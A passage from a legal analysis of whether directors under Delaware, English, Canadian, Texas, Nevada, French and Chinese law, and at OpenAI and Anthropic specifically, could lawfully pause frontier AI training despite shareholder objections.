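Directors have much less freedom when they know that a profitable course is illegal. The leading case concerns Massey Energy, a coal company that had an explosion at one of its West Virginia mines in 2010, killing 29 men. Shareholders accused the directors of tolerating safety violations to increase production. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, refused to block the sale of the company but thought the accusation plausible. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to break the law for profit.

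Under *Massey*, directors may not have their company break the law, even if the violation would earn more than the fine. Some economists and lawyers had argued that a fine is simply a price, which a company should pay when the violation is profitable. Laster wrote in *McRitchie* that this view might pass in an economics course but "gets an F" in one on Delaware corporate law. The fine under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, but directors could not have a company violate its own framework to release a model a month early, even if doing so would earn an extra $500 million.

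In an October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Rhee, the scholar who played down the Ford ruling, treats knowing illegality and failed oversight as separate forms of bad faith. The difference matters for a pause because a board can usually choose how to respond to warnings, but not whether to obey a clear legal order to halt. If a statute forbade releasing a model before certain tests, or a regulator lawfully ordered a developer to stop training, the directors would have to comply even if it cost shareholders billions. The rule is weaker when the law is unclear, because directors who honestly believe they are acting lawfully are not acting in bad faith.

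The same rule can also prevent a pause. Directors who knew that a proposed agreement with competitors was illegal could not sign it, however much good they expected it to do.

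## Shell in the English courts, and the law outside Delaware

In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, sued the company's directors in London for mismanaging climate risk. It argued that Shell's strategy endangered Shell itself, a more conventional claim than McRitchie's complaint about the damage Meta did to other companies. The High Court dismissed the claim before the directors had to answer it. The court's reasons would apply both to a shareholder who wanted to stop a pause and to one who wanted to force a pause.

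### Section 172

*Companies Act 2006, Section 172* (2006) sets out the main duty of English directors. A director must do what he honestly believes is most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders. In deciding, he must consider the long-term effects, employees, suppliers and customers, the community and the environment, the company's reputation, and fairness between shareholders.

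The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on Individual Duties* (2006), call this approach "enlightened shareholder value". The director must still run the company for its shareholders, but must consider everyone else while doing so. The director judges in good faith what counts as success. Paying lip service to the listed factors is not enough, but a director who acts in good faith is not liable for skipping a step that would not have changed the decision.

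A company can also adopt purposes other than its members' benefit, and its directors must then pursue those purposes instead. An English developer could write the safe development of AI into its constitution without taking a special legal form, although an existing company would need 75 percent of the votes to do so. The best-known English developer, Google DeepMind, has a single shareholder, Alphabet, which can decide whether DeepMind pauses.

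### What ClientEarth asked for

Shell's directors had adopted a plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050. ClientEarth thought that the interim targets were too weak and that new oil and gas projects contradicted the plan. It asked for a declaration that the directors had breached their duties. It also wanted an injunction ordering them to adopt a lawful strategy for managing climate risk and to comply at once with a 2021 order from a Dutch court, which had told Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 percent by 2030. (A Dutch appeal court cancelled that order in November 2024.)

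In England a shareholder needs the court's permission to continue a derivative suit. The court considers whether the shareholder's evidence, if unanswered, would justify permission. It must refuse if a director acting properly would not pursue the claim, or if the company has authorised or ratified the conduct. It also considers whether the shareholder is acting in good faith and the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the matter.

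In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Trower (2023) accepted for the sake of the application that climate change posed material risks to Shell. ClientEarth argued that the directors owed more specific duties, such as a duty to give climate risk "appropriate weight", but he held that the weight was for the directors to decide. An honest but unreasonable belief does not breach section 172, and irrationality matters only as evidence that the belief was not honest.

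Directors also owe a duty of reasonable care, which is partly objective. Even so, ClientEarth had to show that the directors could not reasonably have thought they were acting in Shell's interests. Its main witness was one of its own lawyers, who said he had no expertise in climate science or in forecasting oil prices. A more basic problem was that ClientEarth discussed only one risk, while the directors had to balance many. Trower called that balancing "a classic management decision", which courts are poorly equipped to review.

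He also objected to the remedies ClientEarth wanted. The injunction was so vague that judges would have had to settle disputes about how to run Shell. A declaration would have had no practical effect, and shareholders who disapproved of the directors could say so by voting. The strategy won 88.4 percent of the votes in 2021, and a progress report on it won 80 percent in 2022. Finally, he inferred from ClientEarth's holding of 27 shares that its real purpose was to advance its own climate policy.

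In November 2023 an appeal judge, Newey, refused permission to appeal in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*. ClientEarth complained in *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) that the High Court had never considered the merits. That is only partly fair, because although there was no trial, the High Court judge, Trower, went through the charity's evidence in detail and thought it inadequate even without a reply.

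### A pause under English law

A shareholder who sued an English developer for pausing would face most of the same obstacles. She would have to prove that the directors did not honestly believe in the pause, or that no reasonable board could have chosen it. A complaint about lost revenue would again address only one of the factors the directors had to balance, and a court could hardly supervise an order to resume training. English company lawyers regard cutting back as a normal board decision. GC100, an association of senior lawyers at large listed companies, uses scaling back a product line as the worked example in its *Guidance on Directors' Duties* (2018).

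A board that openly sacrificed its shareholders' interests for humanity's would also be in legal trouble under English law, but it could ask the shareholders to approve the pause. If they validly approved it, the court would have to refuse permission for a derivative suit.

English directors are more exposed to damages than Delaware directors because section 232 of the Companies Act makes exculpation clauses void. A director who carelessly voted for a pause could therefore have to pay damages. But the loser in an English case normally pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak claims.

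A shareholder who wanted to force a pause would be in ClientEarth's position. A charity concerned with AI risk that bought a few shares in order to sue would probably fail on motive alone, while a pension fund with 2 percent of the company would not have that problem. The fund could also ask for a more precise order than ClientEarth did, such as one barring the company from starting any training run above a stated size for six months, and a court could easily tell whether the company had obeyed it. The fund would still have to show that no reasonable board would continue training, which would be very difficult while every other frontier developer was still training.

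### Canada and the Bell bondholders

Canadian law gives directors more freedom to put other interests first. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008). In 2007 a group of investors agreed to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, for $42.75 a share, about 40 percent above the market price. They planned to borrow most of the money, and Bell Canada would guarantee about $30 billion of debt. Bell Canada's existing bonds lost about a fifth of their value, and some bondholders sued.

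They lost because the directors had considered their interests and honoured their contracts. But the Court held that directors owe their duty to the corporation alone, and that no principle requires any group's interests, including shareholders', to prevail over another's. The companies had cited *Revlon* to argue that shareholders take priority, and the Court replied that the Delaware cases had not replaced directors' judgment with fixed priority rules. The law firm Osler's *Key Lessons from the BCE Decision* (2008) concludes that Canadian directors have no *Revlon* duty to maximise shareholders' value in a sale.

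The difference would matter in the earlier example of two rival bids for a developer. A Canadian board could probably accept the lower bid, from the buyer who would continue the pause, if it thought that was better for the corporation. Shareholders could still sue for "oppression", meaning unfair treatment that defeats their reasonable expectations. *BCE* did not test such a choice, because BCE's shareholders were getting a high price and 97.93 percent of their votes were in favour of the deal.

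### Texas, Nevada and Washington

Texas law applies to SpaceX, xAI's merger partner. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) wrote a strong version of the business judgment rule into the state's code for listed companies and for others that opt in. The rule covers directors and officers who make a decision or decline to make one, so it would cover a refusal to train a model. A claimant must rebut the rule's presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law.

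Gross negligence is therefore not enough for any claim against a Texas director or chief executive, including claims that a Delaware exculpation clause would not block. Texas law is less clear on directors who deliberately sacrifice the company's interests for the public's benefit, which a judge might call intentional misconduct.

The statute also lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 percent for anyone bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, that would be a $30 billion stake, although shareholders may combine their holdings. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) describes the rule's first big success. An investor with 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares sued the directors after the airline ended free checked bags. Southwest adopted the 3 percent threshold after he had sent his demand letter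 but before he filed suit, and in March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case. Gibson Dunn, which welcomed the ruling, had filed a brief for business groups in support of dismissal. The case resembles a challenge to a pause, because a shareholder objected to a change of business model and the court dismissed his suit without considering whether the change was sensible.

According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, the bill's sponsor aimed to make Texas "the corporate law capital of America". One of its competitors is Nevada, where xAI was incorporated before the merger. Under the Nevada Legislature's *NRS 78.138*, directors may give weight to the interests of any person or group and need not treat the effect on any one group as the dominant factor. Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026*, a guide for practitioners, says that a Nevada board considering a deal need not focus solely on maximising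 value for stockholders. Bishop explains in *Nevada's Director Liability Standard Defeats Another Derivative Suit* that directors are personally liable only for breaches that involve intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

The Nevada Legislature also limited the influence of Delaware's judges. Under *NRS 78.012*, other states' rulings may inform directors but cannot change their duties, so Chandler's opinion on Craigslist would not bind a Nevada court. A Nevada board must still act with a view to the corporation's interests, but it could say much more openly that it had paused for the public's sake. The statute gives outsiders no right to sue a board that ignores their interests, so it permits a pause but does not require one.

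Microsoft, which trains its own models and owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a Washington corporation. Under section 23B.08.300 of the state's code, a director must act in good faith, with ordinary prudence, and in a way she reasonably believes to be in the corporation's best interests. The section does not mention profit. Washington's courts have their own business judgment rule, and in 2009 the state Supreme Court adopted Delaware's approach to when a shareholder may sue without first asking the board to sue. So a suit over a pause at Microsoft would probably end much as it would in Delaware.

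### Delaware's amendments of 2025

Delaware amended its corporate law in March 2025, partly to stop companies from leaving. The amendments created the safe harbour for interested transactions and tightened the rules on records requests, but they do not change what a disinterested director has to aim at or how a court reviews her decision.

The amendments make it harder to argue that a director has an interest in a decision. If the board of a listed company has found her independent under stock exchange rules, the court now applies a heightened presumption that she has no interest in a decision to which she is not a party. A shareholder who thought that her ties to an AI safety group had influenced her vote would need substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption. The amendments also prevent a controlling shareholder from owing damages for a breach of the duty of care, which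 would help a founder with control who pushed for a pause without much preparation.

### France and China

The French developer Mistral is a simplified joint-stock company, a form that lets founders and investors decide in the articles how to run it. Article 1833 of the Civil Code requires a company to be set up in the common interest of its members. Since 2019 it has also required managers to run the company in its own interest and consider the social and environmental issues its activity raises. This wording is easier to reconcile with a pause for safety reasons than Delaware's case law is. But French managers can be liable to the company for faults in management, and the code contains no business judgment rule to protect them. Mistral's investors may also have negotiated a veto over major decisions, which could be a larger obstacle to a pause than the statute.

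The version of China's Company Law that took effect in July 2024 requires directors to be loyal and to act with reasonable care in the company's best interests (article 180). Article 20 requires a company to fully consider employees, consumers, the environment and the public interest. Neither article makes profit the highest aim. Shareholders who have held 1 percent of a joint-stock company for 180 days can bring a derivative suit if its supervisors refuse to sue.

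The board may not make the decision, though. Founders control several Chinese developers, and the law extends directors' duties to controlling shareholders and to "actual controllers" who manage a company without sitting on its board. Article 18 provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, and article 170 gives the Party a leading role in state-funded ones. The state has other means of control over private companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. In 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares.

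If the Chinese government told Chinese developers to pause, they would almost certainly do so, whatever their shareholders wanted. If it wanted them to go faster, their boards would find it very hard to refuse. Some of these developers have parent companies incorporated outside China. Alibaba's listed parent, for example, is a Cayman Islands company whose directors owe duties derived largely from English law, but its operations in China still depend on the Chinese authorities.

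### Whether any of these laws is stricter

None of these jurisdictions has a stricter duty to maximise profit than Delaware. England comes closest, since its directors must also work for shareholders' benefit, but English law has no equivalent of the *Revlon* duty to get the best price. England and France can be harsher on careless directors, which gives directors there a reason to prepare a pause properly but not to reject one.

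A Delaware developer could also reincorporate in another state. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to a plan by the travel company TripAdvisor to reincorporate in Nevada, although minority shareholders objected that they would lose legal protection. A founder with a majority of the votes could make the same move to gain more freedom for a long pause. It would be safer to do so before any lawsuit is filed or threatened, because the court relied on the fact that TripAdvisor's directors were not trying to escape one.

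## OpenAI: a board with the power to halt a release

A developer can also make a pause legally easier while staying incorporated in Delaware, by giving control to someone other than its investors. OpenAI has done this since it first took investors' money in 2019. Its nonprofit parent controls the business, and a committee of that nonprofit can block the release of a model. But when the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, staff and Microsoft forced them to reinstate him within days.

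### A nonprofit with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose backers pledged $1 billion in donations. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions more for computing power and staff, so they set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could sell stakes to investors and employees. According to Weiss, they added safeguards that required a majority of the nonprofit's directors to hold no stake in the business and legally bound the for-profit company to pursue the nonprofit's mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

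OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap removed an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

The cap was probably too high to do this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calculates that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. Microsoft's cap was reportedly lower, at 20 times its first $1 billion. Weiss adds that technology companies invest in AI startups partly to get early access to new technology, which a profit cap does not limit. A pause often requires investors to give up money now for a larger reward later, and Weiss points out that they have less reason to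 do this if their gains are capped.

OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit in charge had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose, so they had no duty to maximise shareholder value. In Delaware, normally only a nonprofit's directors or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce such duties. An investor who complained in 2020 that OpenAI was holding back a profitable model would therefore have had almost no case.

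### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 (Willison 2026), OpenAI published a policy statement called the OpenAI Charter, which is separate from its legal charter. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it feared a race to AGI with no time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

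OpenAI would give up more by keeping this promise than by pausing, because it would have to stop competing altogether. But the promise applies only when another developer is ahead.

It is unclear how much of the promise is left. In April, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* without repeating it. He did not withdraw the charter or mention it, so Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general in 2025 that the company would publish it as a description of the principles it will use.

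The promise therefore still stands formally, but it would be very hard to enforce. OpenAI judges for itself which projects share its values and how close they are to building AGI, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It made the promise to the public, so a rival such as Anthropic could hardly sue over it. In his new principles, Altman anticipates periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is closer to an agreed pause than the old promise was, though it commits OpenAI to nothing specific.

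### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the authority to do this because they controlled the whole group. They answered to no shareholders and had no duty to raise profits.

The staff and Microsoft had other kinds of power. About 700 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Many employees also stood to lose money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that they were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, who began to pull out and considered valuing the shares at zero. A sale the following February valued OpenAI at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier. OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's computers, and Altman had once said that its work would be effectively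 paralysed if Microsoft cut it off.

OpenAI reinstated Altman four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. No court had ordered this, and the directors had the legal right to refuse. But if they had refused, the nonprofit might have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft continued the same work with the same people and without a nonprofit in control. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have voted to take Altman back. Weiss argues more generally that even directors whose interests match the public's may give in to investors and partners if the company would otherwise fail.

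OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive is weaker evidence about a pause than many accounts suggest. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. Staff were defending a popular chief executive against a decision the board had barely explained. They might react differently to a delay if the board showed them test results that justified it.

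Still, staff who opposed a pause could use the same threat. OpenAI planned to let employees sell shares in 2026 at $687.69 each, according to Newswav's *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year'*. At that price, an employee with 10,000 shares would have almost $6.9 million, and would lose about $1 million if a pause cut the company's value by 15 percent. Unlike an ordinary investor, she could take her skills to a competitor. A pause agreed with competitors would weaken that threat, because they would have stopped too.

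### The terms of the 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would have a large stake but no control. AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, to block the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

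OpenAI gave way on control, and the conversion went through in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company and controls it through a special class of shares. Investors and employees received ordinary stock, and the caps on their profits seem to have gone. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main terms:

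- Paragraph 2 gives the foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, and lets it remove them.
- Paragraph 8 requires the company's board "to consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".
- Paragraph 9 gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.
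- Paragraph 11 lets the committee order safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

Paragraph 8 is the strongest answer to the objection from company law because it reverses the positions of the two boards in the earlier example. At OpenAI, the board that delayed its model because humanity mattered more than profit could properly record that reason in its minutes. The board that worried about lawsuits and lost customers would have relied on considerations that paragraph 8 excludes, unless it could connect them to the mission.

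The rule applies only to safety and security, though. If the directors wanted a pause to give workers time to adjust to automation, they would probably have to weigh it against shareholders' interests, as directors of a public benefit corporation usually do. The mission can also be a reason not to pause. The OpenAI Charter says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, and directors could honestly conclude that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival took the lead. Paragraph 8 therefore makes a pause much easier to defend but does not require one.

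The committee's power to stop training is also less clear. Paragraph 11 mentions only releases. Paragraph 9 refers to safety practices in "model development and deployment", so the committee could argue that its approval right covers a dangerous training run, though the company might disagree. The foundation could settle the dispute by replacing the company's directors.

Much depends on how independent the foundation is from the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. Delaware also gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on that board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

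Many of the other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she says that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Normally, Altman or someone he designates gets advice from an internal safety group and then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee would have to step in to overrule that decision.

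OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the consent of California's attorney general, who can take disputes over it to court in San Francisco. The foundation must also give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The notice gives him time to sue, but he cannot veto these changes. The foundation's board decides whether to give up the special shares, so the arrangement depends on the directors wanting to keep it.

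### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and paid for much of its early work, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the mission and profiting from it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. A shareholder who sued over a pause would make the opposite complaint, that OpenAI was doing too little to make money.

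The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). They answered only the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and told the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

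The verdict therefore settled only that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, what the mission requires, or whether the foundation would ever have to halt a dangerous model. Someone who thinks OpenAI is breaking its mission today should sue within three years, but may have no right to sue at all. Delaware does not let donors enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and Musk relied on the law of charitable trusts instead. The two attorneys general are still the most likely to enforce the mission, and they now have specific written terms to cite.

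### Staying private

OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026 but decided in September not to do so that year. Altman had already told employees that if AI began to improve itself quickly, "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

The price was probably more important. In The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, people involved in the discussions said Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation, compared with $730 billion in the last private deal, and that advisers worried about volatile markets. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 13 percent in a day on news of the likely delay. There is thus little evidence that OpenAI stayed private to keep its freedom to slow down.

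A stock market listing would make a pause more uncomfortable, since the share price would show investors' reaction every day. But outside shareholders could not vote the directors out, because the foundation appoints all of them, and a hostile bidder could not take control unless the foundation gave up its special shares. On paper, OpenAI's board is about as well protected from its investors as Meta's board is while Zuckerberg supports it.

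### Amoral drift

Investors and staff can also change a company's course without a vote or a lawsuit. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a process they called amoral drift, in which listed companies gradually abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility and sells. Boards that want to keep control therefore start polluting before a bidder appears. They may do so even without the threat of a bid, because they believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

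This theory does not fit OpenAI in 2023, because the board that controlled it did not answer to shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore adapts the theory, arguing that the pressure came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a large share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI had protected its mission against shareholders, but these groups threatened it more.

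The chapter considers some remedies. A company could give its staff more shares if it met safety targets, but safety is hard to measure, and an award that pays out after three years does little to prevent a danger that might appear in ten. It could also raise money through bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its mission, but too few investors would buy them. The chapter concludes that people who think AI is a serious threat should not rely on companies to solve the problem.

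Weiss similarly thinks formal control matters less than who supplies the money, computing power and knowledge. He also thinks well-meaning outsiders may know too little to judge the risks. Unusual structures may also put off investors and skilled staff whom a careful developer needs. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley professor who defended the Twitter sale, wrote in Fortune that in 2023 "The capital won." He wants courts to check whether boards follow a serious process when they set safety policy, much as they already do when a board sells a company.

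There are signs that OpenAI's commitment to safety has weakened since then. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. Olson (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the foundation's new directors press harder for investor returns and are unlikely to dismiss a chief executive so dramatically again. Removing the word matters less than it seems to, because the 2025 terms give safety more legal protection than the mission statement did. Olson's point about the directors is more worrying, because only they can use the powers those terms grant.

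The best reply to the drift theory is that staff and suppliers do not always want to go faster. OpenAI's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the company paused some of its training twice in 2026. Employees with valuable shares would also lose a lot if an accident ruined the company. OpenAI also now depends somewhat less on Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it from Microsoft.

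This reply shows that drift is not inevitable, but OpenAI's management chose the 2026 pauses itself. The foundation has apparently never imposed a halt against the wishes of the chief executive and most of the staff, the situation that Weiss and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter warn about. The law would now firmly support the foundation, but it also supported the board in 2023. Altman supports a slowdown, so the foundation may not have to overrule him to get one.

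## Anthropic: a listed company that delayed its next model

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, so its shareholders can sell on the day it announces a pause. The listing raised $81 billion, the most that any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days after the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was a first, small test of Gizmodo's prediction in June that the law would make Anthropic put its shareholders first once it was listed.

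An ordinary Delaware corporation could almost certainly have ordered such a short delay. Anthropic's legal form would matter more if a pause were long, expensive and openly meant to benefit people who own no shares.

### What its directors have to balance

A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a "reduction of negative effects", on people or interests other than shareholders as such. Preventing an AI accident would clearly count. Anthropic's chosen benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

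Directors could easily describe a halt to fix a safety problem as "responsible" development. A permanent halt would be harder to describe that way, because the stated benefit is still the development of AI. Directors who decided that nobody could build AI safely might have to argue that responsible development now meant no development, or ask for a change to the charter.

Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the stated benefit against the financial interests of shareholders and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The legislature did not specify how much weight to give each. Unlike an ordinary board, which may help outsiders only as a means to shareholders' long-term gain, Anthropic's board may help them for their own sake. So the directors in the earlier example who recorded that humanity mattered more than billions in lost profit would have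 a lawful reason at Anthropic, provided they had also considered that loss. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider profit when deciding safety questions.

Under Section 365(b), directors who strike this balance satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, by two Delaware lawyers (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), describes this as a business judgment rule written into statute. The best argument against a pause at an ordinary corporation is that the directors did not believe their own business case. That argument would not work against Anthropic's directors, because they need only an honest judgment about all three interests, not a business case.

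Directors are also fairly safe from damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, section 365(c) bars courts from treating a director's failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest. An exculpation clause can therefore cover that failure. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict over how to strike the balance, which helps at a company where many insiders own a lot of stock.

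All of this allows the directors to pause but doesn't require them to. They owe no duty to the people who would benefit from a pause, so someone injured by a Claude model could not sue them for striking the wrong balance. A shareholder who thought the company reckless could sue, but the directors would have the same protection. If they had studied the danger and decided to keep training, the shareholder would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with them.

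### Two million dollars' worth of shares

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balance only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less.

The stock market listing therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. At the valuation of about $2 trillion reported before the listing, 2 percent of the company would have cost $40 billion, while $2 million buys roughly a millionth of it. Some individual investors and many campaign groups can afford $2 million. The court is now equally open to investors who think Anthropic is too cautious and charities that think it is too reckless.

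Shareholders would still have to meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit and then overcome section 365(b). The lower threshold will probably increase the number of lawsuits more than the number that succeed. It still gives Anthropic's directors a reason to record how they weighed each of the three interests, as Greco and Guarnera recommend.

### A student lender short of cash

Delaware's courts said little about these duties until July 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student lender and public benefit corporation. In early 2025 MPower was about to run short of the cash its loan agreements required it to hold. Two existing lenders offered financing that would raise their combined share of the common stock from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. A committee of independent directors hired advisers, looked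 for better offers and accepted the lenders' offer.

Some shareholders sued, arguing that the deal transferred control of the company, so the directors had a *Revlon* duty to get the best price. Everyone agreed that directors of an ordinary corporation would have had that duty. The court held that it does not apply to a public benefit corporation, because a duty to pursue price alone is inconsistent with the statute's instruction to balance interests. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) called this a significant issue that no Delaware court had settled before.

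In the earlier example of two bids, an ordinary board that had decided to sell had to take the higher one. Under the ruling, the directors of a public benefit corporation could accept $930 billion from the buyer who would continue the pause, instead of $950 billion from the one who would restart training, if they judged that the benefit to everyone else was worth $20 billion of their shareholders' money. They could also refuse both bids without first claiming that the company was worth more.

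MPower's directors, though, were rescuing a company that needed cash, and the shareholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. They complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better price, and never challenged how it had balanced the other interests. The court also left open whether it might review such sales more closely in future, by asking if the directors had struck a balance within a reasonable range. One trial judge has said that the price duty does not apply, but no court has yet approved a sale in which directors knowingly gave up a large sum to benefit the public.

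### Seven seats on the board

Anthropic has arranged its votes so that a hostile bid is unlikely to get that far. It issued two special shares that carry power but no right to profits:

- The five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the Class T share. They have no financial stake in how the company performs through it, and they cannot sell it.
- A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the Class F share. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many ordinary shares the founders sell.

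The trust elects three of the board's seven directors, and shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but Ortutay reports that it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Stokel-Walker counts this seat as the trust's, giving it four of seven, but that is only partly right.

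If the founders wanted a long pause and outside investors opposed it, the investors could not replace any director, because they cast 49.9 percent of the votes for three seats and none for the other four. If instead the trustees wanted the pause and the founders did not, the board would split three to three, provided each side's directors voted as their electors wished, and the seventh director would decide. The trustees could not replace a seventh director who voted with the founders unless the nominating committee agreed. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust cannot settle everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

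Directors have the same legal duties whether the founders or the trust elected them, and they are not bound to follow the wishes of whoever elected them. But the structure protects a pause much better if the founders want it than if they oppose it.

The people who can dismantle the structure have changed as well. In 2023 the trust's own lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a supermajority of shareholders could alter its terms, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. In June 2026 the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried still regarded this as the investors' "kill switch", according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. Mowshowitz, who read the public prospectus in October, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold a class of stock that votes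 only on limited matters. So this power seems to have passed from investors to insiders, and changes need the agreement of several groups. That makes a pause safer if the founders support it. If the trustees forced a pause on the founders, the staff would matter a great deal, and employees with valuable shares may side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023.

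Outside shareholders will find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. They can sue only if they hold at least 10 percent of the ordinary voting shares continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). At Anthropic's size, that stake would probably cost well over $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can each enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold.

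### What investors were told before they bought

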